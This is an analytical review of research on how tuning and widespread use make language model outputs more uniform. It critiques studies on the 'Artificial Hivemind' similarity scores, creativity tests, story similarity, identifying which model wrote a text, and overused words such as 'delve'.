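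### One long answer in place of several short ones

Lake and colleagues studied questions that people can reasonably answer in more than one way, including 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, such as who was the greatest woman in history. They compared five answers from the base version of Llama 2 7B with five from its chat version. On the controversial questions, the average share of words that two answers had in common rose from 17% to 36% after tuning. The average answer also grew from 37 words to 412, and longer texts on the same topic tend to share more words anyway.

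For the open-ended questions, the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate how helpful each base-model answer was and whether a chat answer already covered its content. Most base answers with new content were unhelpful, and the chat answer already covered most of the helpful base answers. On the controversial questions, the base model usually answered either yes or no, while the chat model far more often presented both sides.

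Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, in which views vary from one answer to the next, to Overton pluralism, in which one answer covers the range of reasonable views. Overton pluralism is better for most people who ask a question once. Someone who asks whether a diet works would rather read the evidence on both sides than get a confident yes or no at random.

A model's answers can therefore look alike even though each one covers more material. Similarly, much of the variety in Schaeffer and colleagues' count of time metaphors came from answers that listed several metaphors.

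Gathering views into one answer doesn't suit every question. One of the controversial questions was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and giving both sides equal weight there would mislead. Text-davinci-002 failed in a similar way when asked "are bugs real?", because it tended to reply that there was no one answer. A person who asks for one metaphor usually wants one, and a list leaves them to choose.

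The study covered small models and English questions, and GPT-4 made most of the judgements. It found no evidence that tuning systematically suppressed particular viewpoints, but its method can't detect views that the base model already lacked.

### How much variety a task needs

A model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 should always answer 77. If it sometimes gives 76, its answers are more varied but worse. The working can still differ. One answer might add the primes in order, and another might pair them into round numbers. In fiction, the plot, setting and characters should vary as well as the wording.

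In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) generalises this intuition into a scheme based on a task's purpose. Variation is usually error when the aim is factual accuracy, but it is valuable when users want new ideas. A model that represents people or cultures should vary its answers to avoid erasing minorities. A model that must avoid causing harm should behave consistently however a user phrases the request.

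One request can involve several of these aims. When someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain, the answer should always give the same information about dangerous doses and drug interactions, but should offer a range of treatments. A single similarity score for the whole answer can't distinguish the two parts. The scheme helps decide what to measure, but doesn't show how often models get the balance right.

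Varied attempts can help a model find the right answer, so Dhingra may be too strict in treating varied reasoning on factual problems as a sign of unreliability. When Karouzos and colleagues took the most common answer from 16 attempts at each GSM8K problem, the base model's accuracy rose from 56% to 80%, because its wrong answers varied while its correct ones agreed. The final Think model gained only 0.4 points, but it was already right 93% of the time.

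A fairer comparison is between models of equal accuracy. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting across attempts raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. Voting helps only if a model's most common answer tends to be correct, and it made every model less accurate on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed around common misconceptions.

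The view that much of the narrowing is useful is harder to defend for fiction. In the same study, a language model judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's 97% of the time, even though the stories had lost most of their variety in meaning. Most readers would probably accept that trade if they wanted a single story, but a reader who asks for a new story every night may not.

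### When many people use the same models

The case for useful narrowing mostly considers an answer's value to the person who asked for it. A writer can be pleased with an edited paragraph without knowing that the model edits everyone else's paragraphs in a similar way. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied this wider effect using more than 880,000 texts, combining experiments on rewriting with an analysis of trends in published writing. Their paper, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026.

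In the rewriting experiment, the researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT's release. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote them following neutral instructions, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. The researchers report that this reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50%, as unusually simple and unusually complex texts moved towards a common level. In the main results, the fall was significant in ten of twelve combinations of model, instruction and source. In one of the other two, Llama 3's grammar corrections made the abstracts more varied.

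Each original text serves as the baseline for its rewrite, so the experiment is good evidence that rewriting caused the change. It provides little evidence about ideas, because the models mostly kept the meaning. The embedding similarity between the original and rewritten texts was above 0.95 in 87% of cases. The models are also several generations old, and a single human editor working on all 2,000 texts might have had a similar effect.

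The trend data are weaker evidence about causes. After ChatGPT's release, the variance in complexity declined in Reddit stories, local news articles and paper abstracts, but in the abstracts it had already been falling. Sourati and colleagues found that the share of apparently AI-written texts predicted later changes in variance for Reddit and the abstracts, but not significantly for the news articles. For Reddit, they used a delay of 20 months, which is long for a series that ended two years after the release. Changes in who was writing, or what they wrote about, could also have contributed to the decline.

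Rewriting also hid some information about the writers. Classifiers that guessed traits such as age, personality and political affiliation from writing scored about six percentage points lower on rewritten texts. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study, rewriting weakened the link between pronouns and extraversion, but the link between negative-emotion words and neuroticism remained.

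Losing such clues could make it harder to detect depression from someone's writing, but it could also make surveillance and discrimination harder. However, the classifiers erred systematically, more often attributing rewritten texts to older people, men and Democrats. A writer who wanted only better grammar may therefore be mistaken for someone of a different age, gender or political party. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) warns more broadly that standardised writing could make minority forms of language less visible and reinforce dominant ways of reasoning.

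People's ideas also become slightly more alike, on average, when they work with AI. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI. It found a small but statistically significant loss of variety between users, even though individual creativity can improve. A conference version, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), gives the effect as 0.334 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 63% of people using AI would show more sameness than the average for people working without it.

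The effect was larger when people had to generate ideas within a narrow topic than when the task was almost unconstrained. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* quotes the researchers as saying that they also saw the effect in real-world quasi-experiments, and that it resembles the way examples can limit people's later ideas. Their analysis suggests that the sameness may persist after people stop using AI.

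These results show a drawback of using language models, but not necessarily of tuning them. Most of the evidence compares writing with and without AI, and a single untuned model might also make its users' writing more alike. An experiment by Padmakumar and He, which Shypula and colleagues describe, tests the effect of tuning more directly. Essays that people wrote with a model tuned on human feedback were less varied than those they wrote with a base model. To judge whether this narrowing was useful, one would also need to know which essays were better.

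### Homogenisation as a safety concern

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that homogenisation should be a central concern in AI safety. Models reproduce human biases from their training data, and mode collapse can amplify them. The paper argues that the resulting loss "not only harms the minoritized but impoverishes everyone".

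Suppose 60% of the nurses in a model's training stories are women, and the tuned model makes every nurse a woman. Each story could be excellent, so checking the quality of individual stories wouldn't reveal the bias, which appears only across many stories. Whether the bias counts as harmful depends on a judgement about how people should be represented, so the paper offers a framework in which the people affected can specify their own context and values.

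This addresses a different harm from Dhingra's scheme, in which safety calls for uniform behaviour, so the two need not conflict. A model can consistently refuse to recommend a dangerous dose and still vary the people in its stories. In practice, though, training for one can damage the other, and Dhingra warns that improvements in safety can reduce both demographic representation and creative variety. The position paper's experiment found gender bias in Claude 3.5 Haiku's responses to an open-ended story prompt. It tested only one older model with one prompt, so it illustrates the concern but does not show how common the problem is.

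## Whether different models give the same ideas

Jiang and colleagues argue that someone bored with one chatbot's metaphors often won't find different ideas by switching to another company's chatbot. They describe language models as an "Artificial Hivemind", in which each model repeats itself and different models give similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this evidence and concluded that it doesn't establish a hivemind, although in their own counts models overwhelmingly compare time to a river.

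### The similarity scores

Jiang and colleagues gathered 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, and tested models on 100 of them. These included a request for a blurb introducing an invented religion called The Next Exodus Society and a question about what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen.

Each model gave 50 answers to each request, and the researchers averaged the embedding similarity over pairs of answers to the same request. When both answers came from the same model, the average exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model-request combinations. When they came from two different models, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the models. By this measure, answers from some pairs of models are about as similar as answers from a single typical model. In one example, two models gave identical answers.

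Schaeffer and colleagues object that the baseline for these scores, the 0.1 to 0.2 similarity between answers to unrelated requests, is far too low. A blurb for a religion and a paragraph about oxygen share no topic, vocabulary or format, so any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher, whoever wrote them. When they repeated the measurement, a score of 0.8 was higher than the scores of 99.95% of unrelated pairs.

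### How similar two different ideas look

Schaeffer and colleagues provide a stricter baseline, a figure of about 0.7 for answers with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They estimated it in two ways, using answers from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had tested. For 50 requests, they used an algorithm to group the embeddings into clusters and compared answers from different clusters, which gave a median of 0.72. They also had Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each of 15 requests and assign every answer one core idea, which gave a median of 0.70 for answers with different ideas.

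| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different clusters | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, as labelled by Claude | 54% | 20% |
| Pairs reported by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from a run with a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the figures for ordinary sampling are at least as high. A score above 0.8 doesn't show that two answers share an idea, since between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas also score that high. But the pairs in the last row do so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained.

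Suppose that 20% of different-idea pairs score above 0.8 and that every same-idea pair does. Just over half of all pairs would then have to share an idea for 61% to score above 0.8. If 32% of different-idea pairs score above 0.8 instead, the figure falls to about 43%. In reality some same-idea pairs score below 0.8, which would raise both estimates. The estimates are only rough, because the rows of the table cover different sets of models and requests.

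Similarity scores are also a poor guide to whether any single pair shares an idea. For a same-idea pair and a different-idea pair picked at random, the same-idea pair has the higher score only about 73% of the time. The typical score for different-idea pairs also varies widely between requests. By Claude's labels, it was 0.33 for one request and 0.81 for another, so no single threshold can work for all of them.

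The stricter baseline also has a weakness, because models wrote all the answers in it. If models share habits of length and phrasing, those habits also raise the similarity score between an answer about a river and one about a thief. Subtracting that effect makes sense when the question is whether models share ideas. But because the baseline includes those habits, 0.7 doesn't estimate how similar people's answers would be. People's answers might score lower when their ideas differ, but people also sometimes have the same idea, which would raise the score.

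### What a second model adds

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected new answers by asking 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors about twelve topics. Pairs of answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, close to what Jiang and colleagues found with mostly older models.

In the new data, the average difference between answers was 0.191 within one model and 0.341 when all 15 models were pooled. Only one in 15 of the pooled pairs comes from a single model, so the average difference between answers from different models must be about 0.35, which is a similarity of 0.65. A user who asks a second model therefore gets, on average, an answer less like the first than if they had asked the same model again.

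Lower similarity between models may not mean that their ideas differ. For metaphors about time, the same calculation gives a similarity of 0.69 between answers from different models and 0.85 between answers from the same model, yet most of the answers compare time to a river. Much of the extra difference between models must come from how they develop or present the comparison.

### One metaphor with a long tail

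Jiang and colleagues originally wrote that the time metaphors formed "just two primary clusters", the river and the weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues' count of metaphors points to a different pattern. Claude Fable 5 did almost all the labelling for that count, from the text alone. A second copy, which saw none of the first copy's labels, agreed with it on 198 of 200 answers about whether the river was present.

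The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers. The next most common images were a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%). These shares add up to more than 100% because some answers list several metaphors. Of the 37 images, 23 appeared in fewer than seven answers each. So the answers have one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than two clusters.

Most of the less common images come from a few models that answer with lists. Of the 37 images, 26 appeared only in lists. Three Gemini models gave a list more than 80% of the time, while the five OpenAI models never did. About 60% of the lists included a river. Among answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used a river and 5% used a pickpocket, the second most common image.

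The answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected were even more concentrated. The river appeared in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from 43 models, the thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. Only 210 answers had no river, and a model that used the river in half its answers or fewer would account for at least 25 of those. At most eight models can have done so, so at least 35 of the 43 used the river in most of their answers. Different models clearly do share an idea for this request, and the critics' own count is the best evidence of it.

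Models agree more about time than about most other topics. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their twelve topics before collecting any data, and had Claude assign one core idea to each of 100 answers per topic. The most common idea accounted for 72% of answers about change, 68% about time and 63% about the Internet. Time's share is below 80.5% here because an answer that lists several metaphors counts only once. For the other nine topics, the most common idea accounted for 42% of answers or less, with a low of 23% for nature. A model asked for a metaphor about food or beauty is therefore much less likely to give the same idea as other models than one asked about time.

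### Eight models among the fifty closest answers

Jiang and colleagues also measured convergence without using a similarity threshold. For each request, they pooled the 1,250 answers from 25 models, found the 50 that were most similar to one another, and counted how many models had written them. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 could come from one model. On average, they came from about eight models, and for some requests from more than ten.

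Schaeffer and colleagues call this the best-designed measurement in the study, but point out that it has only one reference point. They added another by calculating what would happen if the answers gave no clue to which model wrote them. The 50 would then be like a random draw from the pool. Each model would have about a 12.5% chance of being absent from it, so on average about 21.9 of the 25 models would be represented. Eight is between 1 and 22, somewhat closer to 1.

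The count is hard to interpret even with both reference points. Suppose all 25 models always choose the river, but one uses the same sentence every time. Its 50 identical answers would be the most similar in the pool, so the count would be 1 even though all the models chose the same idea. A low count can therefore mean that models differ or that one is extremely repetitive. No one knows, either, what the count would be for 25 people who each wrote 50 answers.

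Jiang and colleagues have since softened some of their wording. The version of *Artificial Hivemind* dated October 6, 2026 describes "two visually prominent regions" in the plot of time metaphors, whereas the text that Schaeffer and colleagues quote describes two primary clusters. The October version also acknowledges that answers to unrelated requests are not a matched baseline. The main conclusion hasn't changed, and the abstract still describes different models' outputs as "strikingly similar". The dataset includes 31,250 human judgements, but these are ratings of answers that models wrote, so they can't show how varied people's own answers would have been.

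### Models and people on creativity tests

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with people on three standard creativity tests. They tested 102 people, recruited online, and seven models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B. In one test, participants list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a fork or a pair of pants. In another, they start with a word such as "candle" and write a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. In the third, they list ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

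The researchers measured the average embedding distance between responses from different people and between responses from different models.

| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Uses for an object, one-word uses only | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Chain of associations | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The models' answers were more alike than people's on all three tests, even though individual models scored slightly higher than people for originality on two of them.

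Wenger and Kenett worried that models might look alike only because they phrase things alike, for example by starting every use with a word such as "making". They adjusted the instructions until the models' uses were about as long as people's, then repeated the comparison with one-word uses only. The gap fell from 0.28 to 0.14. This suggests that format had inflated the original gap, though very short responses also leave less room for any two people or models to overlap. The test with ten unrelated words is probably the fairest comparison, because people and models all give the same number of single words, and it shows a gap of similar size.

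Switching to another company's model seems to have added little variety. When the researchers compared five Llama models with one another on the uses test, the average distance was 0.441, against 0.445 for models from different companies. But with so few models, they could easily have missed a real difference.

Some of the online participants might have used a chatbot, which would have made the human responses look less varied. To check, Wenger and Kenett compared the online responses with ones that other researchers had collected in person around 2022. The in-person responses were slightly more varied on the uses test and slightly less varied on the other two, so the comparison between humans and models doesn't depend on one group of online workers. A version of the study was published in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett,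 2026).

The study is good evidence that these models' answers, taken together, covered a narrower range than people's on these tests, but it is less clear how far the result extends to ordinary requests. The tests are well known, and the models' training data probably included descriptions of them and sample answers. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, mention another study of the unrelated-words test in which "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of models' lists. That repetition may be specific to the test.

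### Which of two stories is closer

Stories are closer to what people ask models to write. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 prompts from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts and two human stories for each, then had ten models write two stories for each prompt.

Scoring the similarity of two stories from 0 to 1 is hard, so the researchers used triplets. A judge reads a reference story and two candidates, all written for the same prompt, and decides which candidate's narrative is closer to the reference. Suppose GPT-5.2 wrote the reference and one candidate, and a person wrote the other candidate. If the judge picks GPT-5.2's candidate, that counts as a win for GPT-5.2 compared with itself. A model whose two stories had no special resemblance to each other would win about half the time.

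Human annotators in India and Nigeria judged 100 triplets, and two annotators who saw the same triplet agreed 86% of the time. When one model wrote the reference story and the candidates came from another model and a person, annotators picked the other model's story in 91% of judgements. When a person wrote the reference, annotators picked a model's story over another person's in 73% of judgements, but this result comes from only 11 triplets.

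The researchers then automated the judging to cover 53,240 triplets. GPT-5 summarised each story's themes, actions and outcomes, and an embedding model compared the summaries. This method agreed with the human annotators 82% of the time. For most of the models, it picked the model's own second story 80% to 90% of the time. The rate was 74% for Kimi K2.5 and lowest, at 63%, for the Olmo 3 7B checkpoint that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. When the reference was a human story, the method picked the other human story only 30.8% of the time.

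The 80–90% and 30.8% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from pairs of stories by the same model and the second from pairs by different people. A fair comparison would need pairs of stories by the same person, which D K and Hatzel didn't have. The human figure might then be well above 30.8%, since many writers return to favourite themes.

Another of their results is better evidence that different models share ideas. When a model wrote the reference story and a person wrote one of the two candidates, the human story was the closer match only 9% to 17% of the time. The other candidate was usually by a different model from the one that wrote the reference. Models' stories therefore tend to be closer to other models' stories than to people's.

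D K and Hatzel suggest that large models write something like an average story, which would explain why a human story is usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. If stories were arranged along a line, with one person's at −3, another's at +3 and a model's at 0, the model's story would be 3 units from each person's, but the two people's stories would be 6 units apart. Each human story would be closest to the model's, even though the human stories cover a much wider range.

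The 30.8% also depends on which models are compared. In a separate analysis, GPT-5 judged the triplets directly, and the researchers kept only its most confident decisions. It judged another human story closer to a given human story than the model's was 7% of the time for four leading models, 22% for mid-sized open models, and 50% for the small Olmo models. The small models' stories were so unlike the human ones that a person's story was about as far from them as from another person's story. A higher rate can therefore mean that the models write less like people, even if people write no more like one another.

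The choice of stories limits the result further. The human stories were all 200 to 300 words long with at least 100 upvotes, so they represent what Reddit users wrote quickly and other users liked. If readers upvote surprising twists, popular stories will be more varied than ordinary ones. Reddit users also choose which prompts to answer, whereas the models had to answer all of them. As a precaution, the study used pairs of stories posted within 15 minutes of each other for each prompt, which left the writers little time to borrow from one another.

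### Whether models are becoming more alike

All these studies compare models at one point in time. Patel and colleagues tried to measure a trend, using 68 models from 12 developers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model gave one answer to each of the 100 requests from Jiang and colleagues' collection, and listed unusual uses for ten objects. The researchers grouped the models by release date into nine periods and measured the distance between answers from different developers' models in the same period.

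On the uses task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. It fell less on the open-ended requests, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly since 2025. To keep companies with many models from dominating the results, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period. The trend was downward every time for both tasks.

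The trend is therefore consistent in direction but small on everyday requests. The larger fall on the uses task may be due to longer answers. Patel and colleagues combined all of a model's uses for an object into a single text before measuring, so if newer models write longer lists, their lists will overlap more even if they draw on the same range of ideas as older ones. The researchers say they have yet to check the effect of response length. They also can't separate the effect of time from that of models learning from one another's answers or from the same data.

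There is no sign that newer models have solved the problem. Patel and colleagues used the same embedding model as Wenger and Kenett, who measured a distance of 0.74 between people on a similar uses task. The objects and instructions differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a fall from 0.50 to 0.40 moves models further from the human level.

### What a matched human baseline would settle

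Researchers who lack human answers have used other comparisons instead. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) ask post-trained models and their base models for solutions to climate change, then compare the topics that come up. They argue that this comparison is cautious because a base model already covers less than the full range of human opinion. It isolates what post-training removes, but it can't detect an idea that different base models already favour. For example, the Llama, Olmo and Qwen base models all compared doubt to a shadow when given simple prompts. Peter and colleagues also cite a study by Wright and colleagues in which 27 models made a narrower range of claims than a basic web search returned. This is a demanding standard for any single writer, because a search draws on many authors.

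For a matched baseline, people would answer the same requests as the models, with the same instructions and without AI. Labellers who didn't know the source would then sort all the answers by idea. For the time metaphor, the most useful figure would be the share of people who choose the river. The comparison goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and most people might choose it too. If 80% did, the models would be reproducing a human habit, and their use of the river would not be evidence that they narrow the range of ideas. If only 20% did, the models would be far more uniform than the people whose writing they learned from, because two people would both choose the river about 4% of the time, compared with 65% to 81% for two randomly drawn model answers.

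The same data would show how much of the 0.7 similarity between different ideas comes from answering the same request and how much from a style that models share. Shared style would explain little of the similarity if people's river and thief metaphors also scored about 0.7, but a good deal of it if they scored 0.5.

A human baseline is harder to get for repetition within one model than for similarity between models. A person who writes 50 metaphors about time remembers the earlier ones and tries to avoid them, but a model normally starts each conversation with no memory of previous ones. The closest human equivalent would be to ask the same people again after they had forgotten their first answers, which would take months. For similarity between models, one answer from each of many people would be enough.

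The main obstacle is making sure that people, not language models, write the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three requests but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Collecting answers in person would avoid this problem but cost more. Archives from before ChatGPT would also avoid it, but they mostly cover standard tests such as listing uses for a brick, and few people then had reason to write something like a blurb for The Next Exodus Society.

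## Whether different models write in the same style

Response style has to be measured separately, because the popularity of the river metaphor is not evidence that models share a style. Such measurements show that software can usually identify which company's model wrote an answer, which seems to conflict with the finding that models share habits that distinguish them from people.

### Measuring form apart from meaning

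Hu and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, applying 25 measures to answers from 18 models released between 2024 and 2026. The measures cover five aspects of language, including overall meaning, vocabulary, structure and conversational habits such as stock openings and closings. The models' answers were similar in overall meaning but differed in the other aspects.

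To find out which measures match what readers notice, the researchers had eight annotators compare 90 pairs of texts. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the annotators' judgements of similarity in meaning, but only 0.140 with their judgements of similarity in form. With 90 pairs, the second correlation could easily be due to chance. A method that matches two texts sentence by sentence had a higher correlation with the judgements of meaning, at 0.606.

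Most of the evidence for an "Artificial Hivemind" is embedding similarities, which can't show that models share a style. The human study suggests that shared style explains little of the 0.7 baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues estimated for answers with different ideas, because pairs that look alike in form scored barely higher than other pairs. But a habit that every model has would be present in every pair of model answers, so comparing those pairs can't reveal its effect.

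In older models, too, varied wording doesn't necessarily mean varied meaning. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) compared six model families on five tasks, including translation and story writing. Variety of meaning had a correlation of −0.14 with variety of vocabulary and 0.55 with variety of sentence structure. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Evans, 2026) reports that when models exchange messages with one another for hundreds of rounds, the messages converge in meaning although the wording continues to vary.

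Hu and colleagues also found that a newer model's answers resembled one another more than an older model's did, but were no more like those of other models. The differences between models changed significantly on 21 measures, and on 14 of these the models moved apart.

The trend is the weakest part of the study because the models' size and design also changed over those years. Larger models might write differently from smaller ones even if no company had changed its approach to style. A single unusual model could also have a large effect, because if a year's sample contained six models, each would be in five of the 15 pairs compared.

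Patel and colleagues, by contrast, found that models from different developers had become slightly more similar since 2023. The study measured similarity by embedding distance, which mostly doesn't capture form, so both trends could be real. Models could be converging on the same ideas while their vocabulary and layout diverge.

### Recognising a model from its writing

Different models write differently enough that a classifier can usually tell which one wrote an answer. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) sent the same requests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 of each model's answers and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

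The researchers then altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version to see which differences between the models remained.

| Change to the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and layout removed | 95.1% |
| Punctuation and layout removed, words shuffled | 88.9% |
| Punctuation and layout removed, letters shuffled | 39.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
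| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Only the layout kept | 73.1% |

Shuffling the words destroys the grammar and the argument, but a classifier could still identify the model in most cases from the vocabulary alone. Accuracy stayed above 90% after paraphrasing, which changes much of the vocabulary. The models must therefore differ in several ways, so a classifier can use one kind of clue when another is removed.

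Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases and translations that models also differ in the content of their answers. They are probably right, but a paraphrase usually also keeps the order of the points, the amount of detail and roughly the length. Some of the 91.4% accuracy may therefore come from style rather than ideas. Accuracy fell to 58.1% on summaries, which remove much of that detail.

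Some of the clues to which model wrote a response were stock phrases. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". A classifier given only the first word or part of a word identified the right model about half the time. When the researchers told four smaller open models to write in plain text without lists or bold type, classification accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

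Human readers find the task much harder. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles*, the researchers were right only 60% to 70% of the time when choosing between two models, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Where the individual habits come from

Base models also have recognisable styles. Sun and colleagues' classifier told the base versions of the four open models apart 87.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 96.3% for the post-trained versions, because the base models continued web pages instead of answering requests. The difference in layout is easier to interpret, and it shows that distinctive layout comes largely from post-training. Layout alone identified the post-trained models 77.7% of the time but the base models only 38.5%, since base models mostly write plain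 text.

In two further experiments by Sun and colleagues, the source of the example answers affected style much more than the base model did. They first fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues. The classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above guessing. They then fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, one on answers from Llama's assistant and the other on answers from Gemma's. A classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

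A company's models keep some of their style from one version to the next. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on text from one old version each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, then tested them on text from three later versions. Sun and colleagues' method was right 99.6% of the time on the old versions and 72.0% on the later ones. When the type of text was also new, such as patents instead of news, accuracy fell to 65.3%.

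Ko and colleagues' own method did better, with 84.3% accuracy on later versions and 74.3% when the type of text was also new. It trains a small add-on to a language model for each company's family of models, then finds which add-on makes the text most probable. All these figures are far above the 20% expected from guessing, but the drops in accuracy show that much of what a classifier learns about a model is out of date after a few releases.

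The best current models can recognise one another's writing without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies, then asked other models to name the source of each text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight companies, its accuracy was at most 35%. Opus 5.5 usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT.

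Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation may explain these mistakes, which would fit the fine-tuning experiments. Another possible explanation is that Opus 5.5 chooses a familiar name when it is unsure, since its training data probably includes far more text attributed to ChatGPT or Claude than to Kimi. The same study found that models are much better at identifying human authors whose writing is familiar to them. A classifier trained on labelled answers from Kimi and Claude would show whether their styles are hard to tell apart or whether Opus 5.5 is unfamiliar with Kimi's.

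### Habits that models share

A register is a way of using language that suits a particular setting, such as a courtroom or a scientific journal. Many readers believe that chatbots have their own register, and its best-known sign is the word "delve".

Juzek and Ward (2024) measured this impression in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* They searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason, which excluded words like "omicron", and capped the list at 50. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write almost 10,000 abstracts based on summaries of real ones, and kept the words it used significantly more often than the human authors had. This left 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". All 21 were much less common in Wikipedia, news and other collections that resemble likely training data, so pretraining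 alone probably doesn't explain their frequency.

Post-training had a similar effect on one of Meta's models. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and had each version continue them. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 occurrences per million words in the base model's text to 124.9 in the post-trained model's. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, and it used all but one of these more often than they appeared in the abstracts' real second halves.

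The largest percentage increases in that study are unreliable. "Nuanced" rose by more than 8,000%, but the base model had used it only once or twice. Juzek and Ward attribute the overuse of such words to preference training, and participants in their rating experiment slightly preferred abstracts that contained more of them, by 52.4% to 47.6%. However, the post-trained model had also gone through SFT, so comparing it with the base model can't show which stage caused the overuse.

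*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) tested whether companies' models overuse the same words by cutting news sentences in half and having GPT-4.1 mini complete them. For each language, the study used up to 100,000 sentences from before ChatGPT's release and ranked words by how much more often they appeared in the model's endings than in the real ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the real ones. Verbs with similar meanings were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

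Repeating the English test with models from other companies gave mixed results. The GPT model's list had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Claude Haiku's, not far below the 0.96 between GPT runs on different sentences, but only 0.46 with Gemini's. These correlations may be slightly too high because every list uses the same human endings as its baseline, so a word that happened to be rare in those endings would look overused by every model. The results support a partly shared vocabulary, with GPT much closer to Claude than to Gemini.

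The overlap seems stronger in fiction. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models using five prompts. At least one of eleven words appeared in 88.3% of the stories, with little difference between the models. The eleven include the names Elias, Mara and Elara, and words for lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians. Names and settings are part of a story's content rather than its style, but a reader who keeps seeing Elias would recognise chatbot writing just as quickly as one who keeps seeing "delve".

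These words are uncommon in published literature and pretraining data, but Hamilton and Mimno found them in preference data that was probably used to train all current models. If so, models from different companies may share a habit because they were trained on the same dataset, even if the companies' evaluators have different tastes. This explanation is incomplete because lighthouse stories are also rare among the stories in post-training data. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that small datasets can have a disproportionate effect when combined with powerful training methods.

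Models also overuse certain constructions. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the habit of rejecting one description and replacing it with another, as in "This isn't a setback. It's a beginning." The paper argues that RLHF is probably the main cause. But it compares post-trained models with people, not with base models, so its measurements can't test that explanation.

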